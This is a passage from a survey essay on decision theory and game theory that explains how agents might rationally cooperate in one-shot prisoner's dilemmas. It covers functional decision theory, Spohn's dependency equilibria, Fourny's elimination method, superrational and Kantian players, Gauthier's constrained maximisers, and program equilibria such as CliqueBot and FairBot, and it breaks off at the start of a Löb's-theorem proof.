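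Demski points to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims. So far it has produced something closer to evidential reasoning than to the suppositions the theory needs. He admits that the difficulty would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but doubts that any can. If physics is mathematics, a causal decision theorist who imagines acting differently is also supposing a mathematical falsehood. Another reader objected that in physics one can still make such suppositions clearly, by changing the state of a system at one moment and working out what happens next. Functional decision theorists have no equally clear way to change the output of a fixed function.

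Schwarz suggests that Row avoid impossible suppositions by supposing that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, since such agents are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different function from her actual one, and they found that it brings the difficulty back. If Row alone had a different program, Twin would no longer be her copy. She must suppose that his program changes along with hers, and she still needs a reason for assuming that the two programs match, which Hofstadter did not give either.

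### Whether two systems run the same procedure

Even with an account of such suppositions, a player would need to know where else her procedure runs, and MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter. He describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The same physical machine computes the sum and then negates it if the sign means "negative" in that country, but computes what an ordinary calculator does if the sign means "positive". Under some interpretation, even part of the US economy might be running Row's procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

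Demski agrees that a good account of which computations are running must rule out the economy. He thinks people need such an account anyway, for example to decide whether an organism is suffering. This gives others a reason to want an account, but it doesn't supply one. The objection is weakest for exact copies, because anyone who interprets the two machines in the same way will find the same procedure in both, even if she can't say which procedure it is.

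The objection is stronger when the players are not copies. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor can beat chance without running anything like the agent's procedure, so a functional decision theorist should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Demski is willing to take both boxes in some of these cases, but thinks that in others a shared cause might connect the agent's reasoning to her compatriots'. If 10% of Scots chose as they did because of a fairy tale they read as children, a Scot whose choice also came from the tale might suppose that those readers would have chosen differently if she had. The link would exist but might be too weak to affect the prediction.

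Schwarz objects to functional decision theory with the example of a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so he has children. A reader objected that the son's choice would match the father's perfectly only if an endless line of ancestors had all reasoned this way. Schwarz answered that he had meant only a probable match, and that he saw no sense in which the theory's followers do better here.

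### Players who are only nearly alike

Real agents can't do the calculations the theory requires, so they must approximate them. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that two agents will probably do so in different ways, with different shortcuts or amounts of computing power. Their acts then come from two different procedures, and setting the output of one doesn't change the output of the other. If each agent uses the graph as Yudkowsky and Soares do, both will defect, although they are trying to follow a theory meant to make them cooperate.

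The post therefore favours a version that uses conditional probability. The agent asks how likely the other player is to cooperate given that her own procedure outputs "cooperate". Wei Dai seems to prefer this approach too, since Soares has said that Wei Dai doesn't endorse causal graphs and hopes for a method based on conditional probability.

Suppose, for example, that the ideal theory has a definite answer to the players' dilemma, and that each player independently finds it 90% of the time. If Row considers both answers equally likely to be the ideal one, the probability that Column cooperates is 0.82 if Row's procedure outputs "cooperate" and 0.18 if it outputs "defect". These are the same figures as for the siblings from trusting and wary families, so Row should cooperate, but only until she works out the ideal answer.

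A defender could instead draw the graph so that Column depends on Row's procedure with some chance of error, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Row should then cooperate once the probability that Column matches her procedure exceeds the usual 5/7. So whether near-copies cooperate depends on whether Row draws one procedure with occasional errors or two procedures that usually agree, and she has no principled way to decide without a method for constructing the graph.

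The post considers a compromise in which each player treats the other's approximation as partly controlled by the ideal theory and acts as if she were setting the ideal theory's output. The post calls this approach hacky and leaves open whether the players would really be affecting each other. If they are only pretending to, it is unclear why they shouldn't defect.

The technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* presents a related theory that relies instead on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are connected that are true if the agents hold them. If Row and Column each believe that the other will match her or his choice, both will cooperate and their beliefs will be true. They could do this even with quite different procedures. But if each believes that the other will defect regardless, both will defect, and those beliefs will also be true. Row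 and Column therefore still need a way to arrive at the first belief together, and the report bases its theory on open promises to act on such linkings.

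## Equilibrium concepts for players whose choices depend on each other

The theories so far cover how one player should choose. Row forms a view of how Column's choice is linked to hers and works out what to do. But Column is making the same calculation about her, and his choice has to fit her view. An equilibrium concept covers both players at once by picking out choices or beliefs that fit together. In a Nash equilibrium, they fit if nobody would gain by changing their choice alone. Several theorists have kept the idea of an equilibrium but changed this test, so that when one player imagines choosing differently, the other player's choice may differ too.

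### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

*Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (Spohn 2003) proposes an equilibrium concept under which cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) gives a shorter account. Spohn had thought of the concept 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He returned to it because he could not accept that fully rational players must defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, and he decided that the standard treatment of the single round was wrong.

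The concept starts from a joint probability distribution p, which assigns a probability to every cell of the payoff table. In a Nash equilibrium the players' choices are independent, so the probability of a cell is the probability of Row's act times the probability of Column's. Spohn allows any distribution. He interprets it as describing what the players believe about each other, not as a lottery they run.

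The distribution determines p(b | a), the probability that Column does b given that Row does a. Row uses these probabilities in the evidential formula to calculate V(a), her expected payoff from each act a. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that Row has some chance of choosing maximizes this expected payoff, and the same is true of Column.

Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* (1974) already allowed for correlated choices. A mediator draws a combination of choices at random from a distribution the players know, and tells each player only their own part of the combination. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. Spohn compares the two concepts in a game Aumann used, which can be described as two drivers meeting on a narrow road.

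| | Column yields | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that half the time the mediator tells both drivers to yield, and otherwise picks one of them at random to drive on while the other yields. If Row is told to yield, the probability that Column has been told the same is 2/3. Her expected payoff from yielding is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2, or about 4.67, and she gets the same from driving on, 2/3 × 7. If she is told to drive on, she knows that Column will yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each gets 5.25 on average. No correlated equilibrium gives both drivers more than 5.25.

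If both drivers are certain to yield, each gets 6. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who is told to yield, and knows that the other will yield, can get 7 by driving on. It is a dependency equilibrium, though. When Row considers driving on in a correlated equilibrium, she uses the probabilities of Column's choices given that she was told to yield, whereas in a dependency equilibrium she uses their probabilities given that she drives on. She may think that Column would then be likely to drive on too.

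In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator does not help. Defecting dominates whatever the mediator tells the players, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

### The dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0

In Spohn's version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Spohn found two families of dependency equilibria. In the first, the players are in symmetrical positions, and the probabilities of the four outcomes depend on a number x between 0 and 1.

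| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Row defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

The top row adds up to x, so x is the probability that Row cooperates. Dividing each cell by the total for its row gives the conditional probabilities. Column cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if Row cooperates and x/2 if she defects. Therefore

V(cooperate) = 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x

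V(defect) = 3 × x/2 + 1 × (1 − x/2) = 1 + x

Row expects the same payoff from both acts, so she has no reason to prefer either. When x is 1/2, for instance, Column cooperates with probability 0.75 if Row cooperates and 0.25 if she defects, and Row expects 1.5 either way. Each player's expected payoff ranges from 1 at x = 0, where both defect, to 2 at x = 1, where both cooperate.

In this game, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. An evidential decision theorist should therefore cooperate if doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/2. In Spohn's first family, the increase is exactly 1/2 for every value of x, so each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

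In the two extreme cases, some conditional probabilities are undefined, such as the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects when Row is certain to cooperate. Spohn's official definition therefore counts a distribution as an equilibrium if it is a limit of distributions that give every cell positive probability and it passes the test in that limit. As x approaches 1, the value of each act approaches 2, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

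In the second family, one player does better than the other. At one extreme, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Row defecting alone each have probability 1/3, and Row never cooperates alone. Row can expect 2 from either act, and Column only 1. Column would gain nothing by defecting for certain, since he would then be sure that Row was defecting too. The imbalance can't get worse, because *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, proves that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than she could guarantee herself, which in this game is 1.

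### Too many equilibria

Mutual cooperation qualifies for a reason that depends little on the details of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players are almost certain that they will both cooperate, but assign a tiny probability to both playing the Nash equilibrium and defecting. If Row cooperates, she can infer that Column is cooperating too, so she gets 2. If she defects, she can infer that Column is defecting too, so she gets 1. She therefore prefers to cooperate, and this remains true as the probability of mutual defection approaches zero.

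Spohn used this construction to prove that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. A player who departs from the outcome takes her departure as a sign that the Nash equilibrium is being played, in which case no act would earn her more than the Nash payoff. Spohn and colleagues later extended the result to any number of players and to outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as some other dependency equilibrium. They considered this significant because it means individually rational players can always reach a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, one where no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

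However, the proof shows that the concept requires only that Row could consistently believe her defecting would be a sign of Column's, and that Column could believe the corresponding thing about her. Row needs no evidence for her belief. Many bad outcomes also meet this requirement. In the game Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if they both choose High, 1 each if they both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. If each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, she expects nothing from either act and has no reason to switch. The players are then in a dependency equilibrium in which they always choose differently, although no sensible person would play this way.

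The ultimatum game has a similar problem. One player proposes how to divide $4, either three to one in his favour or equally, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. The equal split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that the other player would reject the unequal one. Spohn and colleagues count this in favour of their concept, since proposers in experiments often offer a roughly fair division and the concept can account for this without adding a taste for fairness. But the unequal split is an equilibrium too, and they note that in the full game, with many possible divisions, every division is one. The concept therefore doesn't explain why people prefer the fair ones.

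Even a game with two players and two acts each usually has infinitely many dependency equilibria. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) studied these equilibria geometrically, using a slightly different definition, and found that they typically lie along a curve. In the prisoner's dilemma, the curve splits into two pieces.

One could add the rule that players should choose the Pareto-optimal equilibrium if there is only one. This would require both players to choose High in Hi-Lo and to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The rule does not help in the ultimatum game, where every division is Pareto-optimal. Spohn and colleagues do not try to solve the problem of selecting an equilibrium, which they admit looks even more pressing for their concept than for Nash's.

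This weakens a criticism that Spohn made of Lawrence Davis and Roy Sorensen. They had argued, much as Hofstadter did, that players in the same situation will act alike and should therefore cooperate. Spohn agreed with their conclusion but thought they had taken it for granted, because two players who both defect are also acting alike. He wanted a theory of rationality that would imply cooperation and also apply when the players' positions differ. His theory does apply more widely, but mutual defection is also one of its equilibria. The theory therefore makes cooperation rationally permissible, but the extra rule is needed to make it rationally required.

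### A common cause for both choices

The more basic objection is that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, as Spohn himself put it. If Column moved after seeing Row's choice, his choice could depend on hers. But in a dependency equilibrium her choice also depends on his, so it seems each choice would have to cause the other. Economists had faced the same difficulty with the theory of conjectural variations, in which each of two competing firms assumes its rival will react to what it does. Critics objected that a firm cannot react to a decision made at the same time as its own.

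Spohn answers with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The players' acts come from their beliefs and desires, and something in their past may have shaped both players' beliefs and desires. The two prisoners in the original story, for example, have long committed crimes together. Spohn and colleagues suggest that this gave them plenty of opportunity to form "entangled" beliefs, which they need not give up when the police put them in separate cells.

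Causal decision theorists reply by treating an act under deliberation as an intervention, ignoring its possible causes and considering only its effects. An act treated this way has no causes, so it cannot share one with anybody else's act. Spohn and colleagues object that decision theory itself explains an agent's act by her beliefs and desires, and so has to regard it as caused. Spohn favours what he calls reflexive models, in which the agent's model of the world includes her own state of mind as a cause of her act. In a 2003 paper, he uses them to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He also applies them to the toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a prize tonight for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she then drinks it.

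A common cause explains how the players' choices can be correlated without either affecting the other, but it doesn't by itself explain why Row should act on the correlation. The smoking lesion is also a common cause, and most people on both sides agree that it is no reason to give up smoking. If the common cause is Row's own state of mind, the tickle defence also applies, since she may know that state before she chooses. Eells used that defence to argue for taking both boxes, although Spohn credits him with starting the kind of model that Spohn uses to defend taking one box.

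Spohn adds that the players can choose whether to stay entangled. They can justify cooperating if they do, and will defect otherwise. But if Row can break the entanglement on her own after Column has settled on cooperating, she can defect and get 3 instead of 2. She has a reason to stay entangled only if breaking the entanglement would be a sign that Column had broken it too. The correlation therefore has to cover the decision whether to stay entangled as well as the choice of act, as it did for the players in Drescher's dilemma.

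Spohn and colleagues also found that players will reach a dependency equilibrium if they have entangled beliefs, are rational in the sense of maximising V, know these things about each other, and know that they know them. They also described two ways of gradually revising one's beliefs that lead to a dependency equilibrium if they converge. These results justify dependency equilibria in much the same way that game theorists have justified Nash equilibria. The results assume that the players' beliefs are already entangled, and don't show how many real players have such beliefs.

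### Fourny's elimination of outcomes

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny has developed a concept that gives each game at most one equilibrium. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) assumes that players foresee the outcome and would also have foreseen it if it had been different. He also assumes that they are rational and would still have been rational if they had chosen differently. He calls an outcome consistent with both assumptions a *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. In the games he considers, players do not randomise, and no player is indifferent between any two outcomes.

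To find the equilibrium, one repeatedly crosses outcomes off the payoff table.

1. For each of a player's acts, find the worst payoff it could give her among the outcomes that remain. Ignore any act with no outcomes left.
2. The highest of these figures is what she can guarantee herself.
3. Cross off every outcome that gives any player less than she can guarantee herself.
4. Repeat until nothing more can be crossed off.

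In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player can at first guarantee herself 1 by defecting. That rules out both outcomes in which somebody gets 0. In the two outcomes left, either both players cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 1. Row can now guarantee herself 3 by cooperating, which rules out mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. This reasoning doesn't depend on the players being in the same position, so it also works in games like the following one, where they are not.

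| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row does better with Bottom whatever Column does, and Column's best reply to Bottom is Right. The Nash equilibrium is therefore Bottom and Right, which gives the players 5 and 6. Both would prefer Top and Left, which gives them 6 and 8.

In the first round, Row's worst payoffs are 1 from Top, 0 from Middle and 5 from Bottom, so she can guarantee herself 5. Column's are 0 from Left, 2 from Centre and 3 from Right, so he can guarantee himself 3. Only three outcomes give Row at least 5 and Column at least 3: Top and Left (6, 8), Bottom and Centre (8, 5), and Bottom and Right (5, 6).

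In the second round, Top always gives Row 6, while Bottom might give her 5. She can now guarantee herself 6, which rules out the Nash equilibrium. Column can get 8 from Left, 5 from Centre and 6 from Right, so he can guarantee himself 8, which rules out both outcomes with Bottom. Top and Left is the only remaining outcome.

Row could still get 7 by switching to Bottom if Column stayed with Left. Fourny replies that Column would have foreseen the switch and, still being rational, would not have chosen Left, because it would have given him nothing. Fourny and causal decision theorists both ask what would happen if Row did each act, but Fourny lets Column's foresight vary with Row's act, as Drescher's subjunctive relation does.

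There is at most one such equilibrium. As long as two or more outcomes remain, at least one player has two or more acts open to her. Because there are no ties, those acts have different worst payoffs. She can guarantee herself the highest of these payoffs, which eliminates the worst outcome of each of her other acts. This process continues until one outcome or none remains.

The surviving outcome is also Pareto-optimal. If some other outcome were better for both players, it would have passed every test that the survivor passed. It would then have survived too, but at most one outcome can survive. However, Fourny points out that in some games one player does better than in a Nash equilibrium and another does worse.

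### When nothing survives

The elimination can also remove every outcome. Suppose Row and Column want to spend the evening together, but she prefers boxing and he prefers ballet.

| | Column: boxing | Column: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Row: boxing | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Row: ballet | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

At first each player can guarantee 1 by going to their preferred event, which rules out the outcome where both get 0. Row can then guarantee herself 2 by going to the ballet, because Column would certainly be there, and Column can likewise guarantee himself 2 by going to the boxing. This rules out the outcome where each gets 1, leaving only boxing together and ballet together. Row can now guarantee herself 3 by choosing boxing, which rules out ballet together, and Column can guarantee himself 3 by choosing ballet, which rules out boxing together, so no outcome is left.

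The two outcomes in which the players spend the evening together are both Nash equilibria and dependency equilibria. Fourny's assumptions are too strong for this game, since each player can argue that if she insisted on her favourite, the other would have foreseen it and come along. He tried 12 million games with three acts for each player, and about 9 million had a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

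The concept has another difficulty even when an equilibrium exists. In the larger game above, Row is supposed to choose Top because she would do worse with Bottom, but no possible outcome with Bottom remains after the second round. The functional decision theorist had the same problem when she supposed that her procedure gave an output it doesn't give. Fourny's solution is to let the players reason about worlds that turn out to be logically impossible. He also conjectures that players cannot be perfectly logical, rational and able to foresee each other in every possible world all at once.

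He thinks real players only need to believe the assumptions, not satisfy them. Someone who believes that other people always see through her will be less inclined to betray them, whether or not she is right.

### Symmetric games and superrational types

In symmetric games, where the players could swap places without changing the game, Fourny's equilibrium is the one that Hofstadter's superrational players would choose. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo 2018) defines that choice formally. Everyone must have the same acts available, and an act is *superrationally justifiable* if no player would get more from everyone choosing some other act. Any symmetric game with a finite number of acts has at least one justifiable act, because the players get equal payoffs whenever they all choose alike and so agree on which common choice is best. The game about boxing and ballet has none, because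 Row would like them both to choose boxing and Column would prefer ballet. There is still no justifiable choice if they can randomise with a shared probability, because each would want the probability of his or her favourite to be 1.

Superrational players can also do worse than players in a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Tohmé and Viglizzo, two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The game has two Nash equilibria in which both players get 1. Superrational players, who assume they will choose alike, get nothing from either act. The best they can do is toss separate coins, which gives them 1/2 on average.

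The definition specifies which outcome the players should reach, but not what would lead them to aim for it. Tohmé and Viglizzo use the economist John Harsanyi's notion of a *type*, a complete description of what a player believes, including what she believes about the other players' beliefs. According to Fourny, a player has a superrational type if her own type and act are perfectly correlated with the types and acts she expects of the others. He classes this as an evidential account, since it uses probabilities and makes no claim about what would happen if she chose differently. The types describe exactly what Hofstadter's players have to believe, but give them no reason to believe it.

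The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass started from a much weaker assumption about what the other players would do. Each player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational if she switched to another act, and believes that the others believe this too. She makes no assumption about whether their choices would stay the same. An act is then unreasonable only if the best it could give her is less than the worst that some other act could give her. Removing such acts may make further acts unreasonable, so the test has to be repeated. A separate test for outcomes requires that every player get at least as much as she could guarantee herself.

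In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating might give a player 3 and defecting might give her only 1, so neither act is unreasonable. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass the second test. Fourny (2017) proved in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* that the superrational outcome of a symmetric game always passes both tests.

Suppose everyone gets m when they all make the superrational choice. Any other act gives a player at most m when everyone chooses it, so its worst payoff is at most m. No player can therefore guarantee herself more than m, and no other act has a worst payoff higher than the best payoff the superrational act could give her, which is at least m. The result means that a player who merely stops assuming that the others' choices are fixed can reasonably cooperate. She can also reasonably defect. To conclude that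 she must cooperate, she needs a stronger assumption, such as Hofstadter's or Fourny's.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Economists have proposed two further rules that compare outcomes in which everyone acts alike. The paper *Universalizing and The We* explains both by contrasting two questions. The Nash question is what would happen if I changed my behaviour and nobody else did. The Kantian question, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, is what would happen if everyone changed.

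John Roemer built a separate equilibrium concept on the Kantian question. Players in a *Kantian equilibrium* consider only situations in which everyone does the same, and choose the one that each of them likes best. In the prisoner's dilemma, they compare a payoff of 3 if everyone cooperates with 1 if everyone defects, so they cooperate. Roemer proved that players who follow this rule reach a Pareto-optimal outcome in every monotone game, meaning one where a player is always helped or always harmed when the others do more.

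Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull kept the usual equilibrium concept and changed what the players want. Their players give a weight k, between 0 and 1, to the Kantian question and the remaining weight to what they will actually get. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players who do not randomise, Row's options against a player who cooperates are worth

cooperate: (1 − k) × 3 + k × 3 = 3

defect: (1 − k) × 5 + k × 1 = 5 − 4k

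Against a player who cooperates, cooperating is better when k is more than 1/2. Against a player who defects, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when k is more than 1/3. If k is 0.4, a player will therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. This odd result occurs because, with these payoffs, defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector.

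An evidential calculation can give the same formula, but with a different meaning for k. Suppose Row thinks there is a probability k that Column is her exact copy, and that otherwise he will cooperate whatever she does. If she cooperates she gets 3, and if she defects she can expect 5(1 − k) + k, which is again 5 − 4k. Here k is a probability, so Row can be mistaken about it, and if she finds out that Column is not her copy, she should defect. In Alger and Weibull's theory, k describes how much she cares about doing what would be good if everyone did it, and nothing she finds out about Column makes it wrong.

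The difference is clearest if Row learns that Column has already defected. With a k of 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 to her and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates, knowing that she will get nothing. An evidential decision theorist with the usual preferences would defect, because her choice could no longer be evidence about his. Roemer's rule is a norm about which comparisons each player should make, and a player can also follow it without believing that others would change their choices if she changed hers.

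*Universalizing and The We* treats the Kantian question as one that players can choose to ask. A player who chooses to "universalize" feels as though she had received what she would get if everyone acted as she does. If she cooperates and the other player defects, she feels that she got 3, although she actually got nothing. The paper compares this to forgiveness. If she defects and the other player cooperates, she feels that she got only 1, which the paper compares to guilt.

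With the usual payoffs, the game has one equilibrium in which both players behave alike. Each player universalizes and cooperates half the time, and otherwise defects. On average, each feels that they get 3, as if both had cooperated, but actually gets 2.25. That is still better than the 1 each would get if both always defected.

Preferences like these can lead people to cooperate. Alger and Weibull argue that evolution would favour them, with a k that matches how often people of the same kind meet. But a player whose k is above 1/2 is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma by her own values, since cooperating is better for her whatever the other player does. Spohn and colleagues object that proposals which change the players' utilities remove the dilemma by changing the game. They want to justify cooperation in the game as it stands.

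They also argue that Kantian equilibria are a special case of dependency equilibria, so the same outcome can have two different justifications. Roemer's players reach it because they accept a moral rule, while Spohn's reach it because each expects the other to be like her, an expectation he and his colleagues take to be a natural human tendency. A player can follow the moral rule among strangers without evidence that they are like her, but she needs some evidence of this to rely on the expectation.

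## Cooperation between players who can read or predict each other

Row would not have to rely on her resemblance to Column if she could see how he makes decisions. She could then cooperate only if he was going to cooperate too, and he could do the same. Philosophers have studied this possibility for people who can discern each other's character, and computer scientists for programs that can read each other's code.

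### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit one more. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, explains that Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser*, like the player in a game theory textbook, defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so nobody believes his promises to cooperate. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to do her part in a joint plan if she expects to gain from it, given what she can tell about the other player. She cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

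Gauthier's constrained maximiser would cooperate in some cases where an evidential decision theorist would not. In Hume's example, a farmer who had already received help would stay at home if he were an evidential decision theorist, because he would know what his neighbour had done. A constrained maximiser would return the help, and a neighbour who could see that he was one would have been willing to help him first.

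### How well dispositions must show

The disposition pays only if people can tell who has it. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximisers and the rest always defect. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other with probability p and cooperate. Otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two kinds of people can expect

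constrained: r(3p + 1 − p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: r(5q + 1 − q) + (1 − r) = 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r)

| Share of constrained maximisers | How many times larger p must be than q |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | about 2.1 |

Even if constrained maximisers make up almost the whole population, they must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If they are rare, they need to be much better judges of character, because they meet few others like themselves and many people who would exploit them.

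Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refined Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, which happens when one constrained maximiser recognises another who fails to recognise her. Franssen still thought the argument failed to show that it is rational to choose to be a constrained maximiser. The argument arguably covers only one person joining a population whose other members follow fixed rules and don't choose their dispositions rationally.

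By the formula, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers do better only when they make up more than 20% of the population. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can take that share as given. A population of only constrained maximisers would be stable. So would a population of only straightforward maximisers, since a lone constrained maximiser would have nobody to cooperate with.

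Beckmann also questions whether people can see each other's dispositions. Gauthier's dispositions are supposed to result from rational deliberation, and Beckmann finds it implausible that they would show in a person's face the way emotions may. If they don't, people who merely seem trustworthy will do best.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Even if players can detect each other's dispositions, and Row has become a constrained maximiser for good reasons, she still has to decide whether to cooperate when the time comes, although defecting would give her a better outcome. Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having.

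Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this answer on threats. You and Parfit are on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. You try to make him your slave by threatening to set off a bomb, so he makes himself disposed to ignore threats, reasonably expecting this to stop you. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow both of you up unless he gives you a coconut. His disposition was worth acquiring, so by Gauthier's standard it seems he should refuse and die.

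Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but he later said that a person may abandon a disposition that has failed to make her life go better. Parfit replied with a case in which the disposition had earlier saved his life. In that case it has done him more good than harm, but he still has no good reason to die for a coconut. He thought Gauthier would have to say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still benefits the agent. That version no longer makes it rational to die for the coconut, but it also no longer supports keeping agreements. Row benefits from being trustworthy while she is negotiating, but she would be better off losing that disposition afterwards if she could break her promise quickly and in secret.

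Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports a similar objection about the dilemma itself. Row benefits from having the disposition until Column has made his choice. After that, a disposition to defect would benefit her most, so even by Gauthier's standard she should switch to it. Column can foresee this, so he won't cooperate. If she could not switch, he would cooperate, but then her disposition would be forcing her to cooperate without making cooperation rational. Macintosh instead proposes that the players adopt new preferences, so that each prefers to cooperate with people who have the same preferences. They are then no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma, as with other proposals that change what the players want.

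Parfit and Macintosh do not deny that becoming a conditional cooperator can be worthwhile. Parfit points out that the ordinary theory of self-interest also recommends acquiring useful dispositions, and he denies only that acting on them must be rational. The objection therefore matters less for an agent who can bind herself in advance and has no further decision to make, such as someone who writes a program to play for her.

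To be useful, such a program has to produce an answer when it meets other programs, including copies of itself, and this can be difficult. Macintosh mentions that if each player is disposed to cooperate only if the other has the same disposition, nothing may trigger cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives simple examples. If both players adopt the rule "imitate the other player", they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines which. If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, no pair of acts satisfies both rules. Peter Danielson, who studied agents as programs that can read and run each other, found that such pairs may get stuck in endless loops.

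### Programs that cooperate only with their copies

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's code as input and returns its player's move, C or D. If Row submits P and Column submits Q, the moves are P(Q) and Q(P). A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player would do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

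Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea to Binmore, who considered players that exchange descriptions of themselves before the game but still rejected cooperation. Howard and the economist Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced their result and introduced the name "program equilibrium". Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot:

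CliqueBot(X) = C if X has exactly the same code as CliqueBot, and D otherwise

CliqueBot can make this comparison because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text, a technique called quining.

If both players submit CliqueBot, they each get 3. If only Row switches to another program, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1. The same is true for Column, so neither player gains by switching, and cooperation is a program equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that the players can make credible commitments because each program can inspect the other's code.

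Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The players also need to submit exactly the same text. If Row's programmer calls a variable "x" and Column's calls it "y", the programs don't match and both defect, even though they follow the same rule. An extra blank line would have the same effect. Row could get 3 by copying Column's version, but she has to submit her program without seeing his.

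A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs. Barasz and colleagues consider this a poor solution because someone has to decide beforehand which programs belong on the list and make sure they will cooperate in return. They wanted a program that could determine on its own whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to prove facts about programs. If those axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if the other program will too.

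FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, as Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft using a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. The result is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. This seems to lead to an endless series of proofs about proofs, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both appear consistent with the rule.

Write S ⊢ φ if the formal system S proves the statement φ, and □φ for the statement, expressed within S, that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem applies to any system that includes Peano Arithmetic:

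if S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ

In words, if S can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then S can prove φ itself. S can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it also proves. This is surprising, because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove the conditional for any statement.

To see how the theorem applies, suppose Row and Column have each written their own version of FairBot. Let A be the statement "Row's program cooperates" and B the statement "Column's program cooperates". The proof has five steps.

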